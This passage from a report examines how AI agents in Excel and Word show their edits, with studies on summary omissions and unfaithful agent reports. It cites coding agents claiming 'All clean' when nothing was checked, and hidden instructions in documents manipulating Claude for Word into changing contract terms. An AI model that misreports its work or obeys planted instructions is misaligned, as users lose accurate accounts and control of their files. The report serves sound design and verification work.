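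Asking a model for an overall judgement of two versions has a similar weakness. In the DELEGATE-52 tests, GPT 5.4's ratings were a poor measure of damage when the two documents were similar in length, and the other general similarity measures Laban and colleagues tried did worse. The ratings did better across documents of all lengths, accounting for about 40% of the variation in the detailed scores, probably because a document missing half its text is obviously damaged. An agent's edits usually leave a contract about the same length, which makes damage harder to detect this way.

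### Descriptions from a computed list

When Fu and colleagues put a marker wherever a line was missing, the models' scores improved by 35.7% on average. A computed diff also marks every deletion, so a model given the diff only has to describe the changes.

A language model can still misread the differences that software computes. *HalluJudge* (2026) gives an example in which a programmer changed a program so that it looks up a user in the background. A model that reviewed the diff warned about an attack on the database and recommended rewriting a query, but the diff contained no query.

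*Hallucinations in Code Change to Natural Language Generation* (Liu, Lin and Thongtanunam, 2025) studies the details that language models invent when describing code changes, and points out that the meaning of a change depends on its context. This is also true of changes to office documents. A model that sees only "30 → 60" might wrongly describe it as a new delivery time, so the software should give the model the whole clause, its heading and the file name.

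A model can also answer a narrow question about a single edit. In InkSync, a text editor that Laban and colleagues tested, a model labels whether each suggested edit adds new information. Most participants found the resulting warnings useful in deciding which edits to verify. Other labels, such as "changes a legal duty", may be harder for a model to apply. Grouping changes before labelling them would reduce the number of wrong labels. A model that mislabelled one item in 50 would get about 15 of the manager's 754 individual changes wrong, but probably none of the 12 grouped entries.

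### Checking for omissions and false statements

A developer might ask a second model to check the description. Research on medical notes suggests that this catches false statements much better than omissions. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) tested how well model judges could tell flawed notes from correct ones, with 0.5 being no better than a coin flip. The judges scored between 0.79 and 0.94 when the flawed notes had added or altered content, and between 0.50 and 0.63 when something was missing.

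One way to catch omissions is to list the facts in the doctor's conversation with the patient and check the note for each one. According to *One note in three* (2026), a method of this kind was an improvement but still caught only 24.6% of the notes with an omission. It wrongly flagged 2.7% of the complete notes.

Omissions also seem to be common in medical summaries. In *OmitEHR* (2026), two clinicians reviewed possible omissions from 25 model-written summaries of hospital stays. In 24 of the summaries, they agreed on at least one omission that mattered.

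These rates can't predict how often an agent would omit a contract edit, because a hospital summary has to leave out most of the patient's record, and doctors can disagree about what belongs in it. The agent's software can also check for omissions more easily, since the computed diff lists every difference found and a conversation comes with no complete list of facts. The software can remove the entries covered by the description from the diff and show the rest, without relying on a model to find what is missing.

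False statements are harder to find by subtraction, but a second model can help. Yang and colleagues gave coding agents' reports and the records of their work to GPT-6 Astra. It found 60% of the unfaithful claims when simply asked to look for them, and 87% when told to check each claim for the kinds of error the researchers had seen before. With the second method, 91% of the claims it flagged were unfaithful. The researchers warn that their labels may contain some of the same errors the model makes, so it may do less well in practice.

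### Combining the two

A better design uses software to find the changes and a language model to explain them:

1. The software compares everything the agent could have changed, groups the differences and numbers the groups.
2. A model receives the numbered entries, the surrounding text and the user's request. It writes short sentences and attaches the numbers of the entries that each one covers.
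3. The software fills in the quantities, names and dates from those entries, so the model can't get them wrong.
4. The software rejects any sentence that refers to a missing entry, or that contains a word such as "all" when the group has exceptions. If the model can't correct the sentence, the display shows the computed entry instead.
5. The software lists every entry that no sentence covers, with its old and new values.

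For the manager's job, the result could look like this:

> **8 changes not covered in the summary**
>
> - Anyone with the link can now open Prices.xlsx. Before, only 5 people could.
> - Messages containing "price list" now go to orders@example.com and no longer stay in your inbox.
> - Tom Reid at Northgate, who doesn't buy from this supplier, got the price update.
> - Sam is now responsible for Carver Hotels (previously Priya), Harbour Café (previously Priya) and Millhouse (previously Omar).
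> - The payment clause changed from 30 days to 60 days.
> - The desk lamp's price is now typed in as $30.24 instead of calculated by the formula.
>
> **Summary**
>
> Birch Supplies has replaced Alder Supplies in the contract [18 places] and the customer records [300]. Prices now include the supplier's 5% increase [399 rows], and the customers who buy from this supplier have been sent the new prices [29 emails].

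Clicking a number in brackets opens the corresponding entries. The eight changes the description doesn't cover are the eight unwanted ones, because the model described only the work the manager had asked for. This won't always happen, because a model may also describe an unwanted change that looks like part of the job.

A link between a sentence and an entry doesn't guarantee that the sentence describes the change. The model could write "Updated the contract" and link it to both the 18 new names and the payment term, which would remove the payment term from the uncovered list without telling the manager that it changed. The software should count an entry as covered only if the sentence includes its old and new values or the rule that its group follows. Changes in access, money or legal duties should keep their own line even when a sentence covers them.

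The display should treat the agent's reasons separately because the diff can't confirm them. If the model writes "Payment is now due in 60 days to match Birch's standard terms", the software can check the 60 but not the explanation. About 12% of the admitted errors that Yang and colleagues studied were faulty technical explanations. The display should label such a sentence "The agent's reason" and link to the email or document it came from. If the agent can't provide a source, the display should leave the reason out.

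The same researchers suggest that reports should separate what an agent has confirmed from what nobody has checked. The manager's summary might end with "Outlook sent all 30 emails, but nobody has checked whether they arrived."

### Excel's change history skill

By August 2026, Copilot could describe a workbook's history in Excel. A user can ask what changed in the past week or who changed the values on a particular sheet. According to Microsoft, Copilot can also list the changes it made itself. It writes its answers from Excel's record of edits instead of its memory of the work, so this feature is closer to the combined design than an agent's closing message is.

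It can't cover more than that record does, and the record has the same gaps as the Show Changes pane. Only one of the manager's eight unwanted changes, the desk lamp's typed price, is an edit to a cell. Even a perfect answer could therefore include only that change, and would leave out the open link to the same workbook.

Asking what Copilot changed may not help if another agent made the edits through the manager's account, because the history would probably show them as the manager's own.

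Microsoft directs users to the Show Changes pane to check an answer, and to Version History if they want to restore several changes. Its instructions don't mention links from Copilot's sentences to individual edits, or a list of the edits an answer leaves out. If Copilot reported that prices had gone up by 5%, the manager would have to open the pane and look for the exception. The manager would know that there was an exception if the answer included a line such as "This answer covers 399 of 400 edits in the history."

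### When people read only the summary

A fluent summary may discourage people from opening the list of changes, because it seems to have already told them what is in it. In a survey of 64 professionals that Laban and colleagues ran before testing InkSync, 17% said that when a model returned a new version of a document, they copied all of it. Most of the others said they picked out the parts they wanted, but many people won't make that much effort for a routine price update.

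Yang and colleagues point out that an agent's report is often the only account a developer reads before accepting the work. If programmers rely on the report alone even though they can read diffs, office workers will probably do so at least as often.

Few people would read 754 entries without a summary, so removing it wouldn't solve the problem. It is safer to design the display so that stopping early does little harm. The display above puts the changes that the summary doesn't cover before the summary, where they are visible without a click. A manager who reads only the top half sees the open link and the new payment term, and misses a description of work they already expected.

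The faulty reports in the programming study included phrases such as "All clean" and "All tasks complete", which sound like the result of a check even when nobody has checked anything. The software should remove such phrases from the model's text and add its own closing line only when it has something to report, for example "All 12 entries are shown above. Calendar settings were not checked."

The summary might still lead people to skim everything around it. The developer could check this with a planted-error test that gives one group the grouped list alone, another a summary with a link to the list, and a third the combined display. Some of the summaries should contain a false sentence, because the manager most needs the display to work when the model is wrong. If the group with the list alone found the most unwanted changes, the developer should leave the summary out.

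## How office software displayed AI edits, 2024 to 2026

A developer can test several displays and choose one, but an office manager has to use whatever the software already shows. Microsoft and Anthropic changed how their AI tools display edits several times between 2024 and 2026. Five questions help to compare the results:

- Does the software mark AI edits by default?
- What is the unit of change: a word, a cell or a group of edits?
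- Do the marks show that an AI system made the edit?
- Can the user reverse one edit and keep the rest?
- Can co-workers see the marks?

The comparison covers Microsoft's Copilot and Anthropic's Claude add-ins. Google and OpenAI also make AI tools for office files and may offer similar displays.

### From an Apply button to direct editing in Excel

Until the summer of 2024, Copilot changed a table in Excel as soon as the user asked. Microsoft then made Copilot describe its planned changes first and show an "Apply" button. The user could refine the request before clicking the button. Microsoft wanted to give users more awareness and control, according to the roadmap entry reproduced in cloudscout.one's *402191* (2024).

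This was a propose-and-accept design in which the user made one decision for the whole request. As with any plan, the manager could have approved a sound description and still ended up with a typed price for the desk lamp.

In Agent Mode, Copilot went back to editing the workbook directly, working through a task in several steps. In November 2025, Microsoft was still aiming its improvements at Frontier customers, who get early access to its AI features, according to Neowin's *Here are all the new features Microsoft added to Excel in November* (2025). General release began with Excel for the web in December, followed by Windows in January 2026 and the EU in February, according to Microsoft's monthly posts in Releasebot's *Excel Updates & Release Notes* (2026).

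Microsoft later renamed Agent Mode to Copilot in Excel. In March, a user on Microsoft Community Hub complained that Agent Mode had disappeared from every menu, and learned from a reply that it had been renamed.

Microsoft's *What's New in Excel (April 2026)* (2026) describes a switch above Copilot's prompt box. "Allow editing", the default for many users, lets Copilot change the workbook directly, while "Chat only" limits it to answering questions without changing the workbook. Users can also choose plan mode, in which Copilot outlines its steps before editing.

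Copilot in Excel at first worked only in workbooks with AutoSave on, so its edits went into the shared file without the user saving them. Since July 2026 it has also worked with AutoSave off, and Microsoft's *Copilot in Excel tips* suggests turning AutoSave off to experiment. If a manager then had Copilot change a price, a colleague quoting a customer from the shared workbook would still see the old price until the manager had checked and saved the change.

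If a workbook has unsaved changes, Excel reminds the user to turn on AutoSave before Copilot starts. The reminder protects the user's own work but makes them less likely to try Copilot's edits privately. The user can protect their work and still try the edits privately by saving the workbook first and then leaving AutoSave off.

### Highlights, labels and cards in Excel

In April 2026, Microsoft announced that Excel would highlight the cells Copilot changes and put a green mark on the tab of each changed sheet. The marks disappear when Copilot finishes its turn, which Microsoft says avoids clutter.

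The highlights are therefore most useful to someone who is watching, and they would be gone by the time the manager started checking the prices. In November, Microsoft also began letting people start a task in Excel on an iPhone, put the phone away and get a notification when Copilot had finished. Those users would probably never see the highlights.

*Excel Copilot Got 3 Updates* (Chris Menard Training, 2026) reports that Copilot highlights cells in purple before changing them. It mentions no button to confirm or cancel the change, and Microsoft describes the colour as a way to see edits. The highlight gives users brief notice of a change, but it can help them prevent a mistake only if they can stop the edit at that point.

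Excel's Show Changes pane keeps a longer record. In May 2026, Microsoft added a small flag and a Copilot icon to the pane's cards in Excel for the web, according to the announcement reposted in ElevenForum's *What is New in Excel for May 2026* (2026). The card also names the person who made the change with Copilot, so a colleague can see both that the edit came from the manager and that Copilot was involved. ServiceNow's users did not have both pieces of information.

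Windows Report's *Microsoft Added These New Features to Excel in May 2026* (2026) overstates what the icons do when it says they show exactly where AI contributed, because the pane leaves out formatting, charts and hidden cells. The announcement covers only Copilot, not other companies' agents.

In November, Microsoft began testing summary cards that group Copilot's edits in the pane, saying that checking many edits one at a time is slow. The cards are available only on Windows and only to Insiders, who try features before general release. Microsoft's announcement doesn't explain how Excel forms the groups. A card such as "Price formula updated in C2:C401" would hide the exception for the desk lamp unless it also included "except C212".

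For data cleaning, Microsoft went back to having Copilot ask before making changes. The clean-data skill, which began its general release in October, looks for problems such as extra spaces, inconsistent dates, duplicates and numbers stored as text. According to Releasebot's copy of the announcement, Copilot explains what it found, proposes corrections and lets the user select which to apply.

Suppose the price workbook has two rows for "Desk lamp", one for the black model and one for the white. The manager could decline to delete the apparent duplicate but still accept the corrected dates, provided the display shows which rows Copilot would delete as duplicates. A manager who sees only "Remove 12 duplicates" could easily delete the second lamp along with the other 11 rows. The announcement does not make clear whether a selection covers one cell or every problem of the same kind.

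### Tracked changes in Copilot for Word

Under Microsoft's early plan for Agent Mode in Word, *RM499428* (2025), people would request edits in a chat and then review a summary of the changes in the document. In February 2026, *RM557673* (2026) announced that Copilot would edit documents directly by default, with release planned for March. Users could turn this off, and Microsoft described every change as fully reviewable and reversible.

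Better control of tracked changes came in April, when Hendrich announced that users could turn on tracking from Copilot and that it would mark edits word by word. At that point, only Frontier users with a test version of Word for Windows had the feature. Microsoft's *MC1384426* (2026) scheduled the general release on Windows and Mac for early June to early July. If both releases kept to schedule, there were about three months in which Copilot edited directly by default and most users who wanted marks had to turn on tracking themselves.

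Microsoft's documents conflict on whether Copilot can turn on tracking. The June notice says that users can turn it on from Copilot, but in September Microsoft's help page still listed this as something Copilot couldn't do. The help page is probably out of date, because it also says that Copilot can't add comments, a feature that both the April post and the June notice describe, and a later help page has no such list of limitations. The June notice doesn't cover Word for the web, though, so the limitation may have lasted longer there.

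The manager can avoid the uncertainty by turning on Track Changes in Word before asking Copilot for an edit. Copilot respects the setting, even according to the older help page.

Word-by-word marks are most useful when the edits are small. One of Microsoft's sample requests is for Copilot to turn on Track Changes and tighten a summary without rewriting whole sentences unless necessary. That last condition is worth including in other requests because models tend to rewrite a lot.

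In some shared documents, Copilot shows its suggestions in the chat and waits for the user to confirm them before it makes edits. It does this when it uses Work IQ, which draws on a person's emails, files and meetings. Microsoft says the confirmation step prevents people from accidentally sharing sensitive content with co-workers.

Copilot sensibly asks before editing a shared document, but whether it asks depends on who can see the document rather than on what the edit does. In an unshared contract, it could change "30 days" to "60 days" without asking, and the mistake would be just as expensive once the manager signed.

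### Claude for Excel and Claude for Word

In October 2025, Anthropic told Claude for Excel users that Claude highlighted all its changes. *Use Claude in Excel*, Anthropic's February 2026 help page for the beta add-in, described highlights on every updated cell and "explanatory comments". It didn't specify whether the comments appeared in the chat or in the cells, where hundreds of them would be unreadable.

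Users could also have Claude record its actions on a "Claude Log" sheet. Anyone who can open the workbook can see the log, and it may be incomplete, as any agent's account of its own work may be.

By November 2026, when the add-in was in general release, Anthropic's help page no longer mentioned the highlights, the comments or the log, though the features may still exist.

According to the page, Claude warns users before overwriting existing data. This should cover the lamp's formula, but also the other 399, which the manager wanted to replace. A single warning for the whole column would be accurate, but it wouldn't show that the lamp was an exception.

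Claude also asks for confirmation before risky operations. In the February version, these included formulas that fetch outside data, run code or read files, but not typing in a price. Anthropic's advice to start from a trusted copy of the workbook before asking for wide-ranging edits is more helpful here, because the manager can then compare the two versions.

Claude for Word launched in April 2026. Ticong (2026), in *Anthropic Launches 'Claude for Word' With Built-In AI Editing Tools*, reported that its edits appear as tracked changes, which suggests the marking is automatic. But according to Anthropic's *Use Claude for Word*, the user has to enter a mode for suggested edits, and the add-in's Microsoft Marketplace listing says only that every edit "can land" as a tracked change. In the suggested-edits mode, the manager can reject "60 days" and keep all 18 new names.

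Digital Citizen's *What Is Claude for Word and How It Changes Document Work* says that Word lists "Claude" as the author of each revision, though Anthropic's help pages don't confirm this. If Word does this, the manager can filter by that name to separate Claude's edits from their own. Birch Supplies might also see the name if the manager sends a redline with the original marks.

When Claude works through comments in a document, it edits the passage and replies in the thread to say what it did. If Claude changed a payment term that Priya had asked to keep, she could read the explanation directly below her request.

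Tracked changes could also expose tampering. Anthropic found in tests that hidden instructions in a document could manipulate Claude for Word into changing contract terms. It advises people to use the add-in only with trusted documents and warns that files from the other side of a negotiation may contain such instructions. Yet it also promotes the add-in for reviewing the other side's redlines. For that work, tracked changes should be on by default, because a user who forgets to turn them on might never see an edit caused by hidden instructions.

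### The displays compared

In the table, "unclear" means that the makers' announcements and help pages leave the question open.

| Display | Release | Marked by default? | Unit of change | Identifies the AI? | Reversible one by one? | Visible to co-workers? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot in Excel, Apply button | August 2024 | Yes, before the edit | The whole request | Yes, in the chat | Unclear | Unclear |
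| Claude for Excel, highlights | Described in October 2025 and February 2026 | Yes | Cell | Unclear | With ordinary Undo, latest edit first | Unclear |
| Copilot in Excel, highlights | April 2026 | Yes, until Copilot finishes | Cell and sheet | Only by appearing while Copilot works | With ordinary Undo, latest edit first | Unclear |
| Copilot labels in Show Changes | May 2026, Excel for the web | Yes, in a pane the user opens | Cell or range | Yes | With Copilot's help, since August | Yes |
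| Copilot in Word, tracked changes | Preview in April 2026, general release from June | Only if tracking is on | Word | Unclear | Yes | Yes |
| Copilot in Word, preview in shared documents | Described in September 2026 | Yes, when Copilot uses Work IQ | Unclear | Yes, in the chat | Unclear | Not until the user confirms |
| Claude for Word, tracked changes | Beta in April 2026, general release by July | Only in tracked-changes mode | Inserted or deleted text | Yes, according to Digital Citizen | Yes | Yes |
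| Copilot in Excel, clean-data skill | October 2026 | Yes, before the edit | Proposed correction | Yes, in the chat | Yes, by not selecting it | Unclear |
| Grouped Copilot cards in Show Changes | November 2026, Insiders on Windows | Yes, in a pane the user opens | Group of edits | Yes | Unclear | Unclear |

The manager would do best with tracked changes in Word, which let them reject a single edit and let a colleague see what changed. But both companies leave the marks off until the user turns them on. In Excel, Copilot marks its edits by default, but the marks either vanish quickly or stay in a pane that many users may never open.

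The Show Changes labels reached general release in Excel for the web, so an office may have them in one version of Excel but not another. The grouped cards were still in testing in late November, and Microsoft could still change them.

### Why the defaults moved

In less than two years, Excel went from asking before an edit back to editing directly. Microsoft had justified the Apply button by saying it gave users more control. In April 2026, it made edit mode the main way to use Copilot in Excel, as part of an effort to make Copilot clearer and more consistent (*MC1282571*, 2026). That goal explains why Microsoft wanted one button in a predictable place, but not why the button should open edit mode, since plan mode would be just as consistent.

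Microsoft made a more relevant argument about Word, which is that users can review and reverse Copilot's edits. That helps only if someone notices a mistake in time.

Microsoft announced most of its markings for AI edits only after direct editing was widely available. Agent Mode reached general release in Excel for the web in December 2025, but Microsoft announced the grid highlights in April 2026 and the Copilot labels in May. It said the labels were meant to provide transparency for users and collaborators.

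In discussing tracked changes in Word, Hendrich emphasised legal, finance and compliance professionals who need an audit trail. They probably already know how to turn on tracking. An office manager who edits two contracts a year needs to see the changes just as much and is more likely to forget to turn tracking on.

### What outside users reported

Nearly all of these descriptions come from the companies that sell the products. Microsoft says it tested Copilot in Excel extensively, by hand and automatically, but its account gives no figure for how many wrong edits users notice. The outside reports are individual trials, so they can show that a problem occurs but not how often.

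ICAEW, a professional body for accountants, published one user's account of trying Agent Mode on ticket sales for a comedy show. Copilot correctly interpreted abbreviations such as "conc" and built a dashboard of tables and charts. The user found it a useful starting point but said Agent Mode sometimes gave incorrect data.

In the trial by Chris Menard Training, the user asked Copilot for two new columns showing the difference between each invoice and its cost, in dollars and as a percentage. He also asked it to shade rows where the difference was at least 16%. Copilot shaded the rows but did not add either column until he asked again. Highlighting cannot show a missing edit, so he had to compare the result with his request.

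He could then use the percentage column to check that Copilot had shaded the right rows. The manager could similarly ask for a temporary column showing the percentage rise in each price. If the agent had typed $302.40 for the lamp, the column would show a rise of 950% among 399 rises of 5%. It wouldn't reveal the typed $30.24, because that is also a 5% rise.
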